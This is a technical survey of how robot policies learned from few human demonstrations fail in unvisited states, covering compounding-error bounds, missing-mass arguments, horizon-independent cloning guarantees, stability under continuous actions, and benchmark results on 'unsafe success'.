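# Generalisation error in robot policies and rewards learned from few human demonstrations

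## What demonstrations teach a robot and which states they leave out

Imitation learning trains a robot on recordings of a person doing a task, instead of having someone program the motion by hand. To teach a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, a person might steer it through the task 50 times while a computer logs the camera images, the joint sensor readings and the person's commands. A learning program fits a rule to this log, and the arm then runs on its own. Fifty successful placements contain few moments, perhaps none, in which the cup is slipping, the shelf is already full or somebody's hand is in the way. This is a safety problem because the arm will still act in those moments, with little or no data on what to do.

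A state is the robot's situation at one moment: the angles of its joints, the position of the cup and the shelf, whether anyone stands nearby. The robot observes only part of this. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a camera image can leave an object's mass, friction or contact uncertain. Two different states may therefore look alike to the robot. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. It can be as simple as a lookup table or as complex as a search procedure. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a policy can either fix one action for each state or give probabilities over several.

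A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a human doing the task. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded demonstrations of a cheap arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket, a task close to the cup example. On average, each demonstration lasted 17 seconds and held 514 frames. Fifty cup placements of that length would give about 25,700 state-action pairs.

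There are two main ways to use the pairs. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score under which the demonstrations would count as good choices, and a planner or learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that scores well. Both methods suffer from the missing states, because a cloned policy has no example of the right action there and the demonstrations don't determine the value of an inferred reward there. Several reward functions may fit the same 50 recordings.

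Fifty demonstrations can teach a robot to complete a task some of the time. In Cowling's tests, ACT, a network trained from scratch, delivered the ball in 18 of 40 runs after 50 demonstrations. π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions), delivered it in 27 of 40.

### Three measures of error

Behaviour cloning drives down the training error, which is the average mismatch between the policy's actions and the person's over the M recorded pairs:

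training error = (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, π(sⱼ))

Here π(sⱼ) is the policy's action in recorded state sⱼ, aⱼ is the person's action, and ℓ is a loss such as the squared distance between the two. A large network can push this figure close to zero by memorising the log. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats the figure as an approximation to the quantity the trainer wants, the expected loss over the demonstrator's own distribution of states. This expected loss, called the on-demonstration error, can't be computed exactly because the distribution is unknown, so engineers estimate it on demonstrations they kept out of training. For the cup, the same person would record ten more placements, and a program would compare the policy's proposed action with the person's at every moment. Only the person's commands move the arm during this test.

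Rollout error needs the policy to move the arm. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the total cost J(π) of a run as the sum, over all its decisions, of the expected cost in the states that policy π itself reaches. Rollout error is the difference from the demonstrator:

rollout error = J(π) − J(demonstrator)

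The cost can penalise anything from a dropped cup to a wrong action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) considers a cost of 1 whenever the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's and 0 otherwise. With this cost, rollout error counts the same kind of mismatch as on-demonstration error, but in the states the robot reaches, whereas the other two measures use the states the person reached.

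This is why the first two can be tiny while the third is large. Suppose the cup policy picks a wrong action in one of every thousand states from the demonstrator's distribution, and a run has 510 decisions. If mistakes are independent, about 40% of runs contain at least one. The one-in-a-thousand rate doesn't apply after a mistake, because the arm may now be somewhere the person never took it. In the worst case every later action is wrong too, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of decisions in a run. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and the world doesn't change, an on-demonstration error of exactly zero would close the gap, because the robot would retrace the person's paths.

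*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared training error, held-out error and success on a real arm for four kinds of policy, using 25 held-out demonstrations and 930 runs on the arm. Training error ranked the models in the wrong order. Those trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but did worst on the arm, where ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 runs. Held-out error did little better at comparing different kinds of policy. The model with the lowest held-out error, a version of Diffusion Policy (which builds each action sequence by removing noise step by step), succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Part of that ranking is an artefact, because the study scored Diffusion Policy 24 steps into the future and ACT 100, and errors grow with distance ahead. π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, make a fairer comparison because both were scored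 over 50 steps. After training on 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 5.11 and 4.98, but their success rates were 73% and 38%.

Almost all of that difference came from runs in which SmolVLA's arm never left its rest pose. In the original recordings, the person stays still for a median of 2.8 seconds at the start, and holding still is the correct action on those frames. A policy that never moves therefore scores well on them. When Cowling cut the idle opening from the training recordings, Diffusion Policy's failures to start fell from 106 of 110 runs to 15 of 150. Every uncut demonstration includes the rest pose, but none shows the arm staying there for thirty seconds. A policy can fail badly just by staying in a familiar state far longer than the demonstrator did.

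Among the SmolVLA runs in which the arm did start, lower error on held-out demonstrations still went with higher success quite closely (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be perfect agreement). This fits the argument above that the measure works while the robot's states resemble those in the demonstrations. A separate problem comes from averaging the error over all frames. How high the arm lifts the cup hardly matters, but releasing it a centimetre short of the shelf does, and lifting counts for more in the average because it takes up far more frames. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, restricted the error to short decisive stretches such as the grasp, and aligned the predictions with the way the robot executes them. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success improved from −0.61 to −0.87.

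Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, met the same difficulty with a simulated arm that moves a chess king, where they could run 1,000 trials per model. With 100 demonstrations, the model with the lowest validation loss never succeeded. Later in training, action error was 22 to 24 millimetres whether the model had learned from 100 demonstrations or 10,000, but success rates after a final phase of training at a falling learning rate ranged from 8% to 48%.

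### Where the harm comes from

Ross and colleagues' sum works for harm as well as for cost. Let Pₜ(s) be the chance that the robot is in state s at decision t, and h(s) the harm to expect from the action its policy takes there, counting both how likely an injury or breakage is and how bad it would be. Then

expected harm of a run = Σₜ Σₛ Pₜ(s) · h(s)

with t running over the H decisions. The inner sum splits into two parts, one over states that appear in the demonstrations and one over states that do not:

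Σₛ Pₜ(s) · h(s) = Σ(visited) Pₜ(s) · h(s) + Σ(unvisited) Pₜ(s) · h(s)

A low training error constrains the policy only in the states that the demonstrations visited. If the policy took the most dangerous available action in every other state, its training error would stay the same. A test on held-out recordings would reveal the problem only if they happened to include one of those unvisited states.

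Multiplying the probability of reaching a state by the harm done there also shows which gaps deserve attention. Take three states that none of the 50 cup recordings contain, with invented numbers. In the first, the arm has folded behind its own base in a way its joints do not permit. The robot cannot reach this state, so it adds nothing to the total, whatever the policy would do there. In the second, the empty gripper hovers over bare table, three centimetres to the left of any recorded path. The robot gets there in 30% of runs, but nothing breaks, so this state adds nothing either. In the third, the cup stands half over the shelf's edge above somebody's hand. If that happens in one run in a hundred and the harm is 50 on some scale, it adds 0.5. An unrecorded state therefore matters only if the robot can reach it and either acts harmfully there or makes a mistake that leads to harm later.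 For example, a harmless mistake over the bare table can make the shelf-edge state more likely a few seconds later. The sum counts the resulting harm at the shelf edge, even though the cause came earlier.

With only a few demonstrations, many states go unvisited however skilled the demonstrator is. If the cup slips in one human run out of fifty, the chance that 50 recordings contain no slip is about 36%. For something that happens once in a thousand runs, it is 95%. Selecting which recordings to use removes more of these cases. Kripner and Straka trained only on successful episodes, a common and sensible practice that discards the recordings that end in failure. Some recoveries remain because their scripted demonstrator reopens the gripper and tries again after a missed grasp. Spencer and colleagues express the general point as the robot's chance of being in a state divided by the demonstrator's.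 While that ratio stays below some fixed number, the demonstrations contain at least occasional examples of what to do. If the robot can reach a state that the demonstrator never visits, the ratio is infinite and the data contain no examples of how to recover from that state.

### Two ways into an unfamiliar state

A robot's own errors can take it into states that the demonstrations leave out. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to one side, the cup tilts, and the next image shows a tilted cup, which appears in none of the recordings. This is policy-induced shift, a change in the states the robot meets that occurs because the learned policy acts differently from the demonstrator. The shift can cause further errors, which increase it. In Spencer and colleagues' example, a self-driving car learns from a human driver whose action at each moment is nearly always the same as the one before,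 so copying the previous action fits the recordings very well. On the road, if the car brakes once by mistake, it copies that action and keeps braking.

Environment shift is a change in the objects, scene, instructions or physics between training and use. It harms a policy only if it affects features the policy relies on. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a robot that learns to put a red block in a bowl and then works with a table and bowl of different colours. The part of the policy that picks up the block is unaffected, because it relies on the block's red colour, which stays the same.

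If the original demonstrator took back the controls in the same room on the same day, any policy-induced shift would disappear, because the person does not make the robot's mistakes, but any environment shift would remain. In practice the two shifts mix. Cowling ran the arm in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings. When he brightened it, Diffusion Policy models trained on the uncut recordings started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. The light was therefore part of the reason the arm froze, though 34 runs still never started in the bright room.

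### When a state counts as unvisited

A real robot arm is almost never in a state that exactly matches one in the demonstrations, even during a flawless run. Joint angles and cup positions vary continuously, and a continuous variable has probability zero of taking any one exact value. The distinction used so far, between states that are in the demonstrations and states that are not, is therefore useless for a real arm.

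Rounding each measurement still leaves too many states for the demonstrations to visit. If a state has n variables and each takes one of M values, there are Mⁿ states, which Gammelli and colleagues give as a reason exact planning breaks down. Six joints and two coordinates for the cup, each divided into only ten steps, make 100 million cells. The 25,700 frames from 50 demonstrations could fill at most one cell in about 3,900, and they fill fewer because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Most of the empty cells are states no run would reach, so their emptiness alone is no cause for alarm, but whether a state appears in the demonstrations can't be the test of whether they cover it.

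Distance can define an unvisited state as one that lies further than some chosen radius from every demonstrated state. The harm sum then becomes an integral with its boundary at that radius. Cowling measured the distance from the ball's position in a held-out demonstration to its nearest position in the training set, and found a median of 19 millimetres with 12 demonstrations, 12 millimetres with 50 and 5 millimetres with 200. Whether 12 millimetres is far depends on the task and on how well the policy interpolates between examples. In Kripner and Straka's set-up, a grasp a few millimetres off centre topples the king, while a grasp on a wide mug would still succeed with a larger error.

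The evidence that distance from the training demonstrations predicts failure is suggestive at best. Cowling tested ten placements with models trained on 12 demonstrations. Across all models, the success rate was 22% at the furthest placement, 60 millimetres from the training set, and 25% at the next furthest, 38 millimetres away, compared with 45% at one 9 millimetres away. With ten placements, the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effects of other features, and at the furthest placement the ball was partly out of the camera's view.

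Distance also depends on what is measured. For example, dimming the lights changes nearly every pixel but moves no object. A single nearby demonstration also gives a state little support. With 200 demonstrations, the furthest placement just mentioned lies 6 millimetres from a training ball but still just outside the area the 200 balls span. Density, the number of demonstrated states nearby, captures some of what the nearest distance misses. Neither measure has a natural threshold, so calling a state familiar requires choosing one.

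### Failing safely and succeeding harmfully

Rollout error usually means lost task performance, which is different from what the harm sum measures. An arm that stops halfway and leaves the cup on the table fails the task without harming anyone. An arm that strikes a person on the way to putting the cup on the shelf still completes the task. Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbance, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits. Stopping is not always safe, since the risk depends on where the arm stops and what it is holding.

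The 1,340 runs in Cowling's scaling study show that task success and safety are only loosely connected. In 282 of the 877 failures, the arm never moved and so posed little danger. Another 127 were collisions, of which 79 knocked the ball out of play, 25 hit the basket, 19 the table and 4 the camera. Most of the rest were missed or lost grasps. A success rate counts a motionless arm and an arm that hits the camera equally as failures. It also doesn't record harm in successful runs, because a run that delivers the ball counts as a success even if the arm brushed against something first.

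*SafeStage* (2026) calls that last case "unsafe success", and results from simulators, which can log every contact, suggest it is common. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) notes that on a leading household benchmark a robot can collide with furniture or damage the object it is handling and still receive full credit. *OopsieVerse* (2026) therefore reports task completion and damage-free completion separately, and finds the second substantially lower for GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) has the widest count, covering excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects, unstable grips and contact between the robot's own parts in simulated runs. Fifteen policies averaged above 90% success on tabletop tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe by these rules. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke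 at least one rule. Many of these violations are minor, such as nudging a bowl, and would have small values of h(s) in the harm sum, which is a reason to record the severity of violations as well as their number.

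## Error bounds for discrete choices

When a robot picks each action from a short list, such as move left, move right, close the gripper or wait, the on-demonstration error is the rate of actions that differ from the demonstrator's, ε, averaged over the H decisions of a run. Most robot arms take continuous commands, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that counting mismatches fails there. But the discrete case was studied first, and it shows with little mathematics why a small ε can go with a large rollout error, and when it can't.

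### How one wrong action can ruin a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a policy with error rate ε may cost up to H²ε more than the demonstrator. The derivation assumes that each decision costs between 0 and 1 and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Imagine the robot and the person starting from the same state with the same luck, so that if the cup would slip for one, it slips for the other. As long as the robot's actions match the person's, the two runs are identical. The robot is therefore still in one of the person's states when it makes its first mistake, and the chance that this happens at decision t is at most εₜ, the error rate on the person's states at that decision. After that, the demonstrations put no limit on what goes wrong. In the worst case the robot pays an extra cost of 1 at decision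 t and at each of the H − t decisions that follow. Adding up over t gives

J(π) − J(demonstrator) ≤ Σₜ εₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σₜ εₜ = H²ε

where the last step holds because ε is the average of the εₜ. One factor of H counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the decisions that the mistake can spoil.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, illustrate the bound with a robot that errs at the same rate at every decision and is completely lost after its first mistake. That mistake comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), so

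expected lost decisions = Σₜ (H − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum is about 4.9. Only 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, but those runs lose an average of 51 decisions each. If a mistake affected only the decision at which it occurred, the expected loss would be Hε = 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 would double that loss to 0.2, but it raises the sum to 18.8, almost four times its value at H = 100.

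The bound for H = 100 is 10, about twice the 4.9 in this model. The difference comes from when the mistakes happen. An average error of 0.001 over 100 decisions could consist of a 10% error rate at the first decision and none afterwards. One run in ten would then be lost from the start, for an average loss of 10. Ross and colleagues quote an example from the 2010 paper whose cost has exactly this form. If all the error fell on the last decision instead, the average loss would be 0.1. The same on-demonstration error can therefore lead to rollout errors that differ by a factor of 100. For the cup, a badly chosen grasp can do more damage than a wrong move once the cup is on the shelf, because it can spoil every step that follows.

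### Recoverability

The worst case above assumes that a mistake is final, but often it isn't. If the gripper drifts a centimetre and the demonstrator takes over, three extra decisions might put it right. If it drops the cup and the cup breaks, nobody can finish the task. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, so that a small u means high recoverability.

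Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uHε, provided that ε is the error rate on the states the robot itself reaches. They compare runs in which the robot makes the first t decisions and the person makes the rest, so t = 0 is a demonstration and t = H is an ordinary run of the robot. Increasing t by one gives the robot one more decision, in a state its own actions have led to, before the person takes over. This raises the cost by at most u if the robot's action differs from the person's, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of a difference averages ε over the H increases, so the total increase in cost is at most uHε.

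With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.3 if u = 3 and 10 if u = 100. The larger bound equals H²ε, so measuring the error on the robot's own states does not improve the bound if a single mistake can ruin the whole run. According to Ross and colleagues, for u to be small, the demonstrator must be able to recover from a mistake within a few steps, returning to roughly where it would have been without it.

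To measure ε this way, someone has to say what they would have done in the states the robot reached, which recordings alone don't show. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects these answers over repeated rounds of training. Recordings alone support a weaker version of the result if the ratio that Spencer and colleagues use, the robot's chance of being in a state divided by the demonstrator's, never exceeds some number C. An error rate of ε on the demonstrator's states is then at most Cε on the robot's, and the extra cost is at most HCuε or H²ε, whichever is smaller. With C = 5 and u = 3, the bound in the example above is 1.5. But their analysis assumes unlimited data, so C describes the demonstrator's habits and not any particular set of 50 recordings. If the demonstrator sometimes fumbles and recovers, C could in principle be finite even when none of the 50 recordings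 includes a fumble.

### How much the demonstrations leave out

All of these bounds take ε as given. How small it can be depends on how many states the demonstrations miss. Rajaraman and colleagues worked this out for a finite number of states, |S|, and N demonstrations by a person who always acts the same way in the same state. Their learner amounts to a lookup table. If a demonstration shows the person in state s at decision t, the table stores the action they took there. Every other entry is arbitrary.

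A robot with this table does exactly what the person would do until it reaches a state that no recording shows at that decision. Up to then it has lost nothing. From then on it can lose at most 1 per decision, and so at most H altogether:

rollout error ≤ H × (chance of meeting an unseen state during a run)

The chance of reaching a state absent from the demonstrations is the same for the robot as for the person, because their runs are identical until that happens. It therefore depends only on the person's behaviour. Suppose the person is in state s at decision t with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N to the chance that a new run is in an unseen state at decision t. Adding up these contributions over all states gives the expected value of the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything a sample leaves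 out.

If 20 rare states are possible when the gripper opens, each with probability 0.001, then any one of them is still missing after 100 demonstrations with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. Together the 20 states have a probability of 0.02, of which about 0.018 remains unseen, so about one run in 55 brings the robot into a rare state that its table does not contain. Ten held-out recordings would probably not reveal this, since there is an 82% chance that none contains a rare state. More demonstrations reduce the unseen probability slowly. After 1,000, 37% of the rare probability is still missing, and it takes about 2,300 to bring this down to 10%.

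Common states contribute little to the missing mass because the recordings include them, and extremely rare ones because they hardly ever occur. A state's contribution is largest when its probability p is close to 1/N, and it never exceeds about 0.37/N. The expected missing mass at one decision is therefore at most 0.37|S|/N, and the chance of meeting an unseen state somewhere in H decisions is at most 0.37|S|H/N. Up to H decisions could then be lost, so the expected loss is at most 0.37|S|H²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues use a slightly larger constant, 4/9, and state the result as a rate of |S|H²/N.

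At this rate, even a tiny problem with 50 states and 100 decisions needs about 184,000 demonstrations to guarantee an average loss of at most one decision per run. For an arm whose joint and cup positions are divided into 100 million cells, 50 demonstrations give no guarantee.

No method can do better in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by constructing a world with one dead end, where the robot earns nothing for the rest of the run. In every other state, the person's action leads to a random state other than the dead end, and any other action leads to the dead end. All but one of these states have a probability of 1/(N + 1), the value that makes the missing mass largest. In a state that the recordings don't show, the robot can only guess, because the right action in one state carries no information about the right action in another. Its chance of a mistake at each decision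 is then proportional to |S|/N. A wrong guess leads to the dead end, so the sum for a robot lost after its first mistake applies, and the loss grows as |S|H²/N.

The construction with the dead end gives a stronger result than the 2010 example because it shows that every learner does badly in some world. The 2010 example shows only that some policy with error ε loses H²ε, and a single demonstration there would be enough for cloning to copy the person perfectly.

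It also shows why asking the person for advice during the robot's own runs doesn't help in the worst case. If the robot follows the advice at every decision, the run is one more demonstration. If it ignores the advice once, it goes to the dead end, where it can learn nothing more about the task. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that DAgger can't improve on cloning in this worst case. This is consistent with the uHε bound, because in such a world u is close to H. Advice is useful when the robot can still correct its mistake, as when it has tilted a cup rather than broken it.

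It helps more if the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, as it would with a perfect simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues' method uses this knowledge to reduce the loss to a rate of |S|H^(3/2)/N, a tenfold improvement for 100 decisions. The method copies the person's actions in every state that appears in half of the recordings. In other states, it chooses actions so that, in simulated runs that stray outside those recorded states, the robot visits each state about as often as the person does in the other half of the recordings.

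### When the length of the task drops out

Unlike most real policies, the lookup table learns each state and each time step separately, so what it learns for decision 40 doesn't help with decision 41. A neural network generalises between similar states and normally uses the same weights throughout a run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that for policies of this kind, the error bound for cloning can be independent of the horizon.

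They train with the log loss. For every recorded decision, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the person's action, and training minimises the total. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so this picks the policy under which the complete recordings are most likely. Suppose that there are K candidate policies, that the person's policy is among them, that the person always acts the same way in the same state, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

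rollout error ≤ 8R log(2K/δ)/N

and H does not appear.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single decisions. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the person somewhere in 10% of the person's runs. The chance that it matches all 50 demonstrations is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, whether a run has 50 decisions or 5,000. With a million such candidates, about 5,000 would match all 50 demonstrations by luck, but the chance that any would match 200 is less than one in a thousand. A policy that matches every demonstration therefore disagrees with the person in few runs. It disagrees in equally few of its own runs, because its runs and the person's are identical until the first disagreement. Each run with a disagreement loses at most R, so the average loss is at most R times the share of such runs.

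The H²ε bound still holds. If a policy makes a single mistake in 1% of runs, its error rate per decision, ε, is 0.0001 when runs have 100 decisions and 0.00001 when they have 1,000. ε therefore shrinks as the horizon grows, and the older analysis did not use this.

For policies that never randomise and fit every recording perfectly, counting mismatches gives the same kind of guarantee. The log loss is more robust when training stops slightly short of the best fit. Foster and colleagues show that a policy trained on mismatches can then lose an amount proportional to H again, while the amount lost by one trained with log loss does not depend on H.

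The remaining two assumptions concern the reward and the parameters. R must not grow with H, which holds if a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every decision can earn up to 1 point, R equals H and the bound is linear in the horizon. The logarithm of the number of candidates must not grow either, and that is where sharing parameters over time comes in. If the learner chooses a separate rule for each decision, with K options each time, it has K^H candidate policies, and the logarithm picks up a factor of H. Leaving out constants, the rates are:

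| | Each run scores 0 or 1 | Each decision scores up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every decision | log K / N | H log K / N |
| Separate rule for each decision | H log K / N | H² log K / N |

Rajaraman and colleagues' lookup table belongs in the bottom right corner. With |S| states and A actions, there are A^|S| possible tables per decision, so log K = |S| log A and the rate becomes H²|S| log A / N. This matches their result except for the factor log A.

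In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the demonstrations can't determine the right action in an unseen state. They can if the policy is chosen from a small set of candidates that includes the person's, because any candidate that fits the demonstrations is probably right in most other states that the person would meet. This assumption about the candidates allows generalisation that a lookup table can't provide, but it is a strong assumption when there are few demonstrations. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, but even with a million candidates, R = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound needs 1,400 demonstrations to guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the person's. With 50 demonstrations the bound is 2.8, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

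Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both, the demonstrator was a network trained by reinforcement learning. A second network with the same architecture but new random weights learned from the demonstrator's recordings. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions and rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged 1 at every horizon. With the number of demonstrations held fixed, the rollout error in Walker2d hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer recordings contain more state-action pairs.

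In two other tasks, performance got worse as the horizon grew. The decline was slight in a simple driving game, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, and clear when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks themselves, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy and the set of candidate policies therefore has to grow with H. The size of the demonstrator network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, did increase with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the car.

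These experiments were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and they confirm it under those conditions. The learner had the same architecture as its demonstrator, and the environment did not change between training and testing. Spencer and colleagues had already criticised the standard simulated benchmarks on these grounds in 2021. They found that plain cloning does well on them if the network is large enough to represent the demonstrator, and concluded that such benchmarks are too easy to reveal compounding error. A person steering a robot arm by sight and touch is harder for a learner to match than the demonstrators in these simulations.

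### Demonstrators that a policy cannot copy exactly

A person may act differently in the same state, passing an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next. For such a demonstrator, Foster and colleagues' guarantee improves only with the square root of N in the worst case. Cutting the bound on the loss to a tenth then takes 100 times as many demonstrations, instead of ten times as many.

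The error bounds are worse if no candidate policy matches the demonstrator. This can happen when, for example, the person placing a cup on a shelf remembers having checked the back of it, while the policy sees only the current image. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case by measuring how far the distribution of a policy's runs is from the demonstrator's. They constructed examples in which one candidate comes very close to the demonstrator, yet log-loss cloning picks a policy whose squared distance is greater by a factor that grows in proportion to H, the number of decisions in a run. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each decision can have this problem, including methods that query the demonstrator. Other estimators avoid it in principle, but they need impractical amounts of computation.

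When the demonstrator makes slips, the number of demonstrations needed also depends on the horizon H, the number of decisions in a run. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who takes an unintended action with probability η at each decision, and a learner that has to match the intended behaviour. A recording is free of slips with probability (1 − η)^H, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly as the inverse of this probability. With slips at 1% of decisions, the learner can need about 2.8 times as many demonstrations for a run of 100 decisions, and about 170 times as many for a run of 510, the length of a cup placement. This is so even if the learner knows how often slips occur and what they look like. If the learner can query the same unreliable demonstrator in states that it reaches itself, the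 number needed grows only as a power of H.

Querying can therefore help a great deal, despite the worst-case results above. It can help even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent, depending on how one measures annotation effort. Rajaraman and colleagues and Foster and colleagues count whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single states, since a person can label one moment from a robot's run without going through the other 509. With M labels, they guarantee a loss of about uH log K / M, compared with RH log K / M for the same number of state-action pairs from ordinary recordings. Labelling therefore gives the better guarantee for the same effort as long as one label takes less than R/u times as much effort as a recorded pair. This ratio is about 33 if a whole run is worth 100 and a single mistake loses at most 3. In simulated walking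 and hopping tasks with 1,000 decisions per run, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a further advantage of querying the demonstrator when the learner's policy is too simple to copy the demonstrator's. Such a learner may still be able to represent the value of each action, which is the total reward expected if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Their algorithm queries the demonstrator in the learner's own states and finds a policy that earns as much reward as the demonstrator's without copying every choice. They prove that recordings alone are not enough to do this in general. In their simulations, the advantage was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

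### Average loss and rare harm

Foster and colleagues' result qualifies the claim that a robot's safety depends on its behaviour in states outside the demonstrations, because it bounds how often the robot's own mistakes lead it there. If a policy departs from the demonstrator's behaviour in 1% of runs, and the harm in any run is at most 50, those departures add at most 0.5 to the expected harm, however badly the policy acts afterwards. A policy that rarely leaves the demonstrated states therefore need not be accurate outside them. When imitation fails, Gao and colleagues likewise advise examining data coverage, training choices and changes between training and use, rather than blaming supervised learning itself.

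The qualification doesn't extend to environment shift, because all of these bounds compare the robot and the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Staying close to the demonstrator's behaviour includes acting correctly in rare states that the demonstrator would also meet. For example, a cup might slip once in a thousand runs for both the robot and the person. If the person would catch it and the policy doesn't, the policy has departed from the demonstrator's behaviour, even though it didn't cause the slip.

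A bound on average loss, like a success rate, can also hide rare, severe harm. If the reward is 1 when a cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise, a harmless failure gets the same score as one that injures someone. Recoverability measured by this reward has the same weakness, because a mistake that hurts somebody may not reduce the reward.

Changing the reward solves part of this. Foster and colleagues' bound holds for any reward within the stated range, including one that gives 1 if nobody gets hurt and 0 if somebody does. But with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee only that the robot's injury rate is at most 10 percentage points above the demonstrator's. Reducing that margin to one in 100,000 runs requires 14 million demonstrations. A robot trained on 50 might be that safe, but this bound could not establish it.

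## Error bounds for continuous movement

The bounds for discrete choices depend on how often the robot's action differs from the demonstrator's. When commands are real numbers, such as a gripper speed of 0.2137 metres per second, the robot's action almost always differs from the demonstrator's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for a simple problem. A learner sees n noise-free points on a curve whose slope never exceeds 1, and predicts its height elsewhere. The error in height can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case the learner's chance of getting a height exactly right is zero, however large n is.

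With a mismatch rate of 1, the H²ε bound allows a loss of H², which is more than the maximum possible loss over H decisions. The horizon-independent guarantee for cloning also fails, because its proof relies on policies that match whole demonstrations exactly. Exact matching is possible in special cases, such as when the curve is known to be a straight line and two points determine it, but nobody has such a formula for how a person puts a cup on a shelf.

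A policy with real-valued commands therefore deviates from the demonstrator's path at the first decision of nearly every run, perhaps by a fraction of a millimetre. Its safety then depends on whether the deviation stays that small.

### Whether a small disturbance dies out

Suppose someone nudges the arm a centimetre off its path, and the computer sends the same commands it would have sent without the nudge. If the arm drifts back to its path, the system is open-loop stable, or stable without feedback. In normal use, the policy receives the arm's new position and changes its commands. If the arm returns to its path under those commands, the system is closed-loop stable, or stable with the policy in the loop. A good policy can stabilise a system that is unstable without feedback, and a bad one can destabilise a system that is open-loop stable.

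Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, which compares two runs of the same system:

distance after t decisions ≤ C ρᵗ × (initial distance) + Σₖ C ρ^(t−k) × (difference in commands at decision k)

Here C is at least 1, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a disturbance fades. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a one-centimetre nudge shrinks to 3.5 millimetres after ten decisions. If command errors add one millimetre of deviation at every decision, the total deviation they cause never exceeds 10 millimetres, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

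If the robot is stable in this sense when the learned policy controls it, its rollout error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total command error on the demonstrator's states, where L measures how sharply the policy's commands change with the state. This factor does not depend on the horizon. With L = 1 and the numbers above, it is 30. However, the learned policy may not keep the system stable even if the demonstrator does.

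A system with a single number for its state shows how this can go wrong:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Let x be the gripper's distance from its intended path in metres, and let u now stand for the command. With no command at all, the distance grows by 20% at each decision. The demonstrator uses u = −0.7x, which halves it. The learner has settled on u = −0.1x, which lets it grow by 10%. Starting from x = 0.01, the demonstrator passes through 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, and in each of these states the learner's command is wrong by 0.6x. The summed squared error is

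0.36 × (0.01² + 0.005² + 0.0025² + …) ≈ 0.00005

After 50 decisions the demonstrator's distance has practically vanished, and the learner's is 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1.2 metres.

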